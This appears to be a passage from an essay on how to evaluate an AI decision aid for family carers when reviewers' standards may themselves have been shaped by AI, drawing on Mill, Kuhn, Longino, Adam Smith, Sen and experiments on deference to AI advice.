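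Results can also show that experts' expectations were wrong. In July 2026 Shin beat KataGo two games to one, with a two-stone head start and much more time to think. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), people in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a success.

The carers' evaluator could likewise pay an experienced nurse to look for situations in which the kind of plan the aid usually recommends goes wrong, and could count events such as falls and emergency admissions. Counting events takes large samples. Suppose that within six months 30% of the unaided carers' parents have a fall, against 20% of the aided carers' parents. With 100 families in each group, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 290 families per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.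 By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the aid with a new version. Some events, such as admissions, also depend on someone's judgment. If hospitals start using AI to decide whom to admit, the number of admissions may change even if the parents' health doesn't.

Outcomes rarely settle value questions. Suppose a father wants to stay at home, and his daughter is exhausted from looking after him. Falls and hospital stays can show the harm each arrangement does, but not how much his wish should count against her health. Evaluators already take a position on this when they choose which outcomes to count. One who counts only falls, for example, will favour residential homes. The family also sees the results of only the option it chose. Asking the daughter a year later whether she chose well brings back the problem of self-ratification.

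Even in Go, players care about questions that game results can't settle, such as whether a way of playing is art. The forum post *Article* (towforce, 2026) quotes Lee Sedol as saying that he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art.

### Reviewers with little exposure to AI

For value questions, the evaluator may have to look for reviewers whom the aid's standards have not influenced, much as Adam Smith and Amartya Sen recommended distant spectators. They might come from a region where care services don't use AI, or speak a language that chatbots handle poorly.

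Reviewers who have never used the aid may still have changed their standards. On Chatbot Arena, first-time voters in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models than first-time voters in May 2023. They had no recorded history on the site, so they probably arrived with the harsher standard, although later arrivals may also have been a different kind of person. The evaluator should therefore test these reviewers too, for example with the pairs of short care plans described earlier.

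If the distant panel prefers the aided pages by as much as the usual panel does, shared contamination becomes a less likely explanation for the preference. If it doesn't, the reason may not be AI, since people in another region may think differently about whether parents should live with their children. Having both panels rate the same pages every year helps, because cultural differences that existed at the start can't explain why the usual panel gradually moves away from the distant one.

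A panel of people who don't use chatbots will stop working as a reference as AI spreads. Panel members will start to use chatbots, and those who still don't will be less and less typical of the people around them.

### Models trained only on old text

A language model trained only on text older than chatbots can't have learned from them. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text written before 1913. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on English text published before 1930. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is less reliable, because it may still use what it learned about later events.

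In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted whether the model would call various morally contested situations good or bad. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. This shows that a model of the past can change people's views, but not that it can judge the quality of anyone's work.

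The carers' evaluator could use such a model as a reviewer by asking it to choose between aided and unaided pages, then checking whether it favors the same kind as today's reviewers. A model with a 1913 cutoff would have no information about modern home care, so a 2022 cutoff would be more suitable. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. But these models can only continue a text. The evaluator could use them to measure how predictable a page would have been in 2022, but that is a better measure of how ordinary the page's style is than of how good its reasoning is.

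Modern standards can also enter a model trained on old texts when developers teach it to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues limited the answers used in this stage of training to vocabulary from historical documents. That keeps out modern words, but perhaps not a modern idea of how to organise a helpful answer.

A model with no modern influence might still be a poor substitute for the people of its time. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test for such models, warns that modelling old texts may not produce a model of the minds that wrote them. Yakura and colleagues agree that talking with Talkie doesn't establish what people believed in 1930. The model's standards won't drift, but its knowledge becomes more outdated every year. If its judgment of a page differs from that of today's reviewers, that is at most a reason to look at the page again.

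### Old mistakes

Old references preserve the mistakes of their time as well as its standards. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model trained on pre-modern Chinese texts, acknowledges that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, including some that are offensive today.

The same can happen with stored marks. Suppose markers in 1990 gave high marks to care plans that assumed a daughter would give up her job. They would have given lower marks to plans written with an aid that asks whether her brothers could help. An evaluator who corrected today's ratings to the 1990 standard would mistake this real improvement for drift and remove it. References from the last few years before chatbots became common are usually best because they contain fewer outdated assumptions.

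## Telling a corrupted standard from an improved one

Old marks can show that reviewers' standards have changed, but not whether they changed for the worse. Social workers who now mark a plan down for ignoring what happens if the carer falls ill may have picked this up from a chatbot, and they may also be right. An evaluator who suspects that most reviewers have learned from the aid has to decide how much their approval is still worth. A short argument suggests that it is worth very little:

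1. A reviewer's approval supports the aid only if she would probably have withheld it had the aid made people's judgement worse.
2. A reviewer who took her standard from the aid would approve either way.
3. Nearly all available reviewers took their standard from the aid.

So the approval of available reviewers shows little about whether the aid helps. If the argument is sound, everyone who could check the users' work is, like the users, judging the aid by standards it helped form.

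### What an approval is worth

Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the aid is equally likely to improve or worsen the carers' reasoning. A reviewer with her own standard approves of the aided pages with probability 0.8 if the aid helps and 0.3 if it harms. Her approval multiplies the odds that the aid helps by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%. A reviewer with the aid's standard approves with probability 0.9 if it helps and 0.85 if it harms, so her approval multiplies the odds by only 1.06. If the evaluator is equally likely to get either kind of reviewer, averaging the two gives approval probabilities of 0.85 if the aid helps and 0.575 if it harms.

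| Reviewer's standard | Approves if aid helps | Approves if aid harms | Chance aid helps, after approval | Chance aid helps, after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 22% |
| The aid's | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| Even chance of either | 0.85 | 0.575 | 60% | 26% |

The argument applies only to approval. An evaluator learns more when a reviewer who shares the aid's taste rejects its pages than when she approves them, because she rarely rejects them. So a panel may still be able to show that an aid is bad, even if it can no longer show that an aid is good.

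A larger panel helps only if the evaluator knows what share of the reviewers have absorbed the aid's standard. If half have, about 85% of a large panel will approve of a helpful aid and about 58% will approve of a harmful one, and 100 reviewers are plenty to tell the two aids apart. But if all the reviewers have absorbed the standard, about 85% will approve of a harmful aid too. An 85% approval rate could therefore come from a helpful aid and a panel where half have absorbed the standard, or from a harmful aid and a panel where everyone has.

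### How well the premises hold up

A reviewer's approval is no evidence that a standard has improved if she was equally likely to approve a corrupted one. But reviewers can also give reasons, and an evaluator can often check those without trusting the reviewer. If a reviewer writes that a plan leaves a frail man alone from nine at night until eight in the morning, anyone can look at the plan and see whether she is right.

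The phrase "made people's judgement worse" is also ambiguous. It clearly applies when the aid leads carers to overlook a danger, but it is unclear whether it applies when the aid leads them to give their own health more weight against a father's wish to stay at home. An evaluator has to decide whether that change is for the worse before filling in the probabilities for that case.

Nobody has shown that nearly all available reviewers took their standard from AI. Many people still don't use chatbots, and even right after working with a biased AI, people in the tissue-sorting experiments repeated its mistake in at most a third of cases. A person may also absorb only part of an AI's standard. A social worker who has come to like tables of options may still notice that nobody is there at night, so her answer to a narrow question about safety can be more useful than her overall mark.

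The weakest premise is that a reviewer who learned her standard from the aid would approve the aid whether it helps or harms. That depends on what she learned. If the aid taught her to ask who will be there at night, she may approve with probability 0.9 if it helps and only 0.1 if it harms. Her approval would then raise the chance that the aid helps to 90%, more than approval from a reviewer whose standard did not come from the aid would. A standard is not wrong just because the reviewer learned it from the aid.

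A harmful aid is more likely than a helpful one to teach people a standard that hides the harm. Suppose that 90% of harmful aids do so and the other 10% teach the better standard. Reviewers then approve of a harmful aid with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.78, and their approval raises the chance that the aid helps to only 54%. The possibility that reviewers learned a better standard from the aid therefore does little to make their approval informative, unless the evaluator has separate grounds for thinking the standard is good.

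### Schools, books and religions

Schools and churches shaped the standards of whole populations before AI systems did. According to the online journal Glass Bead, the French philosopher Louis Althusser thought that children at school learn rules of good behaviour along with the skills they will need at work. Adults then judge schools by standards they learned there. Their judgement can still have value. People have had good grounds for criticising schools and churches, and have often used what those institutions taught them to do so. For example, a pupil who learns in science lessons to ask for evidence can also ask for it in religious instruction.

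*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) describes millions of people using chatbots framed as spiritual guides or even deities.

AI aids differ from earlier sources of teaching mainly in how few of them there are. A monastery school and a trade union's evening class taught different things, and a library holds books that contradict each other, so someone taught by one source could usually find a critic taught by another. A handful of AI models now advise people in most countries, and Spiro's forecasting results suggest that models from different companies make similar mistakes. A developer can also change what all its users hear with a single update. A reviewer may even consult the same system that helped write the page, whereas adults who judge a school's former pupils usually do so without the school's help.

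Other differences make AI easier to check than a religious community. Chatbots have spread so fast that most experienced social workers trained before chatbots existed, while few people in a long-established religious community remember a time before it. An evaluator can also withhold an AI aid from a random half of a group, or ask it the same question a thousand times to find out which answers it tends to give, which nobody could do with a church.

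Mass influence alone does not make people unable to judge its source, but it does leave fewer outside critics. Philosophers have proposed several ways to judge a standard when nobody is completely outside it.

### Judges who know both sides

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill (1863) asked how to rank two kinds of pleasure, such as intellectual and bodily ones. He proposed consulting people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the more desirable, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Mill held that a fool who thinks his life better than Socrates' does so because he knows only his own.

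By this rule, the aided carers are better judges than the unaided ones, because they have made decisions both with and without the aid. An evaluator could get more judges like this by having each carer make one decision with the aid and one without it, in random order.

People who get used to one option may lose the ability to appreciate the other. Mill acknowledged that people who abandon the higher pleasures for the lower ones "have already become incapable" of the higher, and he compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies if nobody feeds it. Someone who has taken every decision to a chatbot for three years may remember deciding alone but no longer see what was good about it.

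This explanation also lets Mill disqualify any experienced judge who disagrees with him. A defender of the aid could similarly dismiss its critics as people who never learned to use it, and a critic could dismiss its satisfied users as people who have forgotten how to think alone.

Mill even wanted to shape the judges. Later in the same chapter, he proposes that education and public opinion should tie each person's happiness so closely to the general good that the person cannot imagine being happy at its expense. People raised this way would endorse Mill's morality, but their upbringing would have already determined their verdict.

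An evaluator can test whether aided judges still understand the older standard by asking them to predict how unaided judges will mark a set of pages. If an aided judge predicts those marks about as well as another unaided judge would, she probably still understands the older standard and prefers a different one. If she can't, her preference counts for less, because she may no longer understand the standard she is rejecting.

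### Arguing from inside a standard

Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described what happens when scientists disagree about the standards themselves. A paradigm, in his sense, includes the theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares, and with them its idea of what a good solution looks like. When two paradigms compete, each side relies on its own paradigm to argue for it. Kuhn did not think this makes the arguments wrong. Supporters of a new paradigm can show others what science would be like under it, which may be very persuasive, but they cannot compel anyone who declines to adopt it. He concluded that there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community.

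Near the end of the book, Kuhn asks why scientific revolutions always look like progress. One camp wins completely, and the winners are very unlikely to call their victory a step backwards. They also train the next generation, who learn from new textbooks instead of the old works and come to see the past as a straight line leading to the present. Kuhn concedes that this partly resembles the rewriting of history in Orwell's *1984*. Revolutions bring losses as well as gains, and scientists tend not to notice the losses. If social workers who have adopted the aid's standard write the training materials, their students will also be confident that care planning has improved.

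One objection is that a community talked into a worse standard would then count as having made progress. Kuhn replies that scientists switch paradigms only if they believe the new one solves a recognised problem that nothing else can, and preserves much of the old one's ability to solve problems.

This reply works better for science than for care plans, because experiments can't settle value questions. The reply also relies on members of the community to decide whether a new paradigm meets the two conditions, and they may decide differently once they have been won over.

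The philosopher Helen Longino (1996) examines how a community could find the assumptions that all its members share in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*. Data support a theory only together with background assumptions, so the same data can support different theories. Similarly, a table of options is evidence of careful thought only to someone who assumes that careful people compare options side by side. People who all share that assumption have no reason to mention it.

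Longino's remedy is criticism from different points of view, under four conditions. There must be public places for criticism, and the community must change its beliefs in response. Critics need shared standards to appeal to. Members must be equal enough in intellectual authority that no side wins through power or by shutting out dissenters. She argues that under these conditions, no assumption can dominate merely because it is common or invisible.

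The shared standards can be criticized too. Longino suggests that a community can examine one while temporarily holding others fixed. Reviewers could hold safety fixed and ask whether plans with tables are any safer, then hold respect for the parent's wishes fixed and ask whether tables help plans respect those wishes.

Even very respectable standards may need defending. Kuhn listed accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness as values that guide scientists' choices. Longino compares his list with values she finds in feminist writing about science. Those values also include fitting the data, but they favour novelty over agreement with accepted theories, and recognising many kinds of thing over reducing them to one. A preference for tidy plans needs at least as much defence as a preference for simple theories.

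But having a forum for criticism does not ensure that anyone will criticize. If all the social workers in a country had learned from the same AI, they could meet, listen and argue as equals without anyone questioning the table. Longino requires the community to include all relevant perspectives, but its members may not notice that one is missing if nobody holds it any more.

*On the Social Nature of Objectivity* (Eigi 2015) discusses Justin Biddle's objection that Longino's account requires people who are completely open to criticism, and that such people could in principle criticise their own beliefs without others. Eigi replies that even they would need a community. This seems right for absorbed standards, because being willing to give up an assumption does not help someone who has never noticed making it.

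Solomon's dissertation, which starts from Kuhn's work, emphasises how professional hierarchies and shared social assumptions limit where criticism comes from. The carers' evaluator could therefore ask some of the elderly parents what is wrong with the plans, since the plans are about them and no profession has trained them in how to read one.

### Spectators at a distance

In a passage that AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* reproduces, Adam Smith says that people can judge their own motives only by looking at them through someone else's eyes. He calls this imagined observer the "impartial spectator." People learn how others see them from those around them, so the observer they imagine may share those people's prejudices.

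This only partly worried Smith. He thought custom easily changes people's sense of beauty, but can only warp their moral sentiments, not entirely pervert them. If that is right, a reviewer's taste in layout will change sooner than her concern for a man left alone at night. But in *The theory of moral sentiments* Smith also held that custom does much more damage to particular practices than to a nation's general manners. His example was infanticide. Bee quotes his explanation that people had become familiar with it in the earliest period of society, and that because the practice never stopped, they later failed to see how terrible it was.

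The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen took up Smith's spectator in "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002) and *The Idea of Justice* (2009) (Bréban and Gilardone 2020). Closed impartiality is fairness among the members of one group, while open impartiality also includes the views of outsiders. A panel of social workers all trained in the same country offers only closed impartiality, even if none of them has a stake in the result. *Distant voices* (Fraser 2014) describes Sen's spectator as a device for keeping a society's moral deliberations from becoming parochial by bringing in outside views.

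Reviewers from far away are not independent enough if they use the same chatbots as the locals. Where their judgments do differ, there still has to be a reason why their view should correct the local one. Fraser finds Sen ambivalent between essentialism and cultural relativism, and relativism would make such a reason hard to give, because the reviewers' view would be just another local view.

In *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, Richardson (2021) defends Smith against the charge that a conscience formed in one community can never move beyond that community's standards. Richardson argues that contact with outsiders also shapes people's consciences, so they can revise judgements that rest on local prejudice. This defence requires outsiders whose consciences were formed differently, and widespread use of the same AI systems might leave no such outsiders.

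An evaluator can avoid part of the difficulty by asking distant reviewers for objections instead of scores. A reviewer from a country where parents usually live with their children might ask why a plan never considers moving the daughter's family into the father's house. The local reviewers can consider that question on its merits without deciding whether that country's standards are better than their own.

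### Acceptance produced by what it justifies

A state may claim to be legitimate because its citizens accept it, when it has used its own power to make them accept it. Bernard Williams addresses this problem with his "critical theory principle" in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), the principle is that coercive power should not itself produce people's acceptance of the justification meant to support it.

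Unlike a state, an AI developer can't imprison people who stop using its aid. That difference matters for whether the developer has wronged anyone, but less for whether users' approval is good evidence. Approval is weak evidence that an aid is good if users would have approved of a bad one nearly as often, whether a threat or a pleasant conversation produced that approval.

Taken literally, the principle seems to rule out too much. Every lasting institution helps educate the people who accept it, and a good school leads its students to approve of good schooling. So the principle needs an account of which ways of producing a belief discredit that belief. Aytac adds that the principle conflicts with Williams's own realism, his aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life.

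On one plausible account, a belief is suspect if people would give it up once they understood how they came to hold it, and an evaluator can test whether they would.

### Telling reviewers where a standard came from

Suppose an experiment has shown that using the aid for a month raises the share of social workers who choose a plan with a table from 50% to 65%. The evaluator shows this result to a random half of a panel that has used the aid, and gives the other half a note about something unrelated. Everyone then chooses between new pairs of plans. If the informed half choose the table 52% of the time and the others 65%, much of the preference disappeared once people knew the aid had influenced it.

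Reviewers may also drop a standard because they dislike AI. To test for this, the evaluator should include a clearly sound standard that the aid also taught, such as checking who will be there at night. If informed reviewers reject both standards, they are probably reacting to the mention of AI.

Keeping a standard is weaker evidence in its favour. People sometimes keep a habit after learning that it is suspect, as the warnings in the tissue experiments suggest. A reviewer may also defend her preference for tables by saying that she learned it from the aid and that the aid is good at this sort of thing, which is epistemic circularity again. The evaluator should ask her for a reason that does not mention the aid.

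### Defending a standard in older terms

That reason should make sense to someone who does not yet hold the standard. Kuhn's two conditions can serve as a test. A defender should be able to show people who hold the older standard that the new one solves a problem they already recognise and keeps most of what the older one achieved.

The requirement that a care plan cover the carer's illness passes the test easily. A social worker in 2019 already cared whether a parent would be left alone, and would see that if a daughter caring for her father gets flu, he has nobody to help him out of bed. Requiring a table of options might pass if families who draw one up overlook fewer services. It would be much harder to persuade her that a plan should give everyone's interests equal weight if she believes the decision to leave his home is mainly the father's.

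People should write these defences without AI, because a chatbot can produce a fluent case for almost any standard. The evaluator could then give each defence and a critic's reply to social workers who trained before chatbots and rarely use them.

Reviewers should watch for words that have changed their meaning. Newton's laws seem to follow from Einstein's as a special case for slow-moving bodies, but Kuhn denies this because "mass" means something different in each theory. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. Similarly, "taking the father's wishes seriously" may once have meant that somebody sat down and asked him, and now mean that his wishes have a row in the table. Someone who defends the current practice using the new meaning has not shown that it meets the older standard.

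Some real improvements would fail this test at first. The markers in 1990 who assumed that a daughter would give up her job might have seen nothing wrong with that assumption. But they may well have believed that brothers and sisters should share burdens fairly, and a defender of the new standard could have appealed to that belief. People seldom change all their standards at once, so a defender can usually find some older belief to appeal to. If there is none, the evaluator has reason to suspect the new standard but not proof that it is worse.

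### Following reasons or deferring

People who adopted a standard because they understood the reasons for it would probably have rejected one with bad reasons, whereas people who deferred to the aid might have adopted almost anything it recommended. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to tell these two groups apart in three experiments on everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, somebody has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

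In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed a human philosopher had written it. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

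The second experiment, with 490 people, varied how good the AI seemed before it gave advice about a dilemma. One version answered participants' questions sensibly. The other suggested, for example, that someone with lazy teammates should try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated the second version's advice far lower, but when both versions then gave the same advice about the dilemma, it influenced people about equally.

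People were not simply relying on the AI's reputation, so the third experiment tested, with 663 people, whether they were following its reasons. Everyone was advised to take the selfish option. One group also read good reasons for it, another read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Advice with only the restatement made answers about 7 points more selfish, and good reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more altruistic, which the researchers had not predicted.

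Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. That fits the results, but the evidence that good reasons add nothing is weaker than it looks. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 7, so good reasons may have doubled the advice's effect. The restatement also reminded participants of the higher price, so they could supply the main reason themselves.

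Participants who read good reasons were more likely to say that the AI's reasons had made them rethink their answer, but they did not change it significantly more than those who read none. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor test of whether they thought a standard through.

People defer to human advisers as well as to AI. In an experiment with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) found that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human.

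Both studies measured answers to particular dilemmas soon after the advice, not lasting standards. The carers' evaluator can test a standard by looking at cases where the reason for it does not apply. For example, a table of options is useful when a family has several realistic options, but it is padding when there is only one because the father refuses to move and nobody can afford paid help.

Reviewers could choose between plans with and without a table, both for families with several options and for families with only one. If they choose the table 65% of the time when there are several options and 45% when there is one, they seem to be following the reason for using a table. Detecting a drop of that size takes about 95 reviewers for each kind of family, if each reviewer makes one choice. If they choose the table 65% of the time in both cases, they are rewarding the table itself, and the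 evaluator should give little weight to their approval of aided pages with tables.
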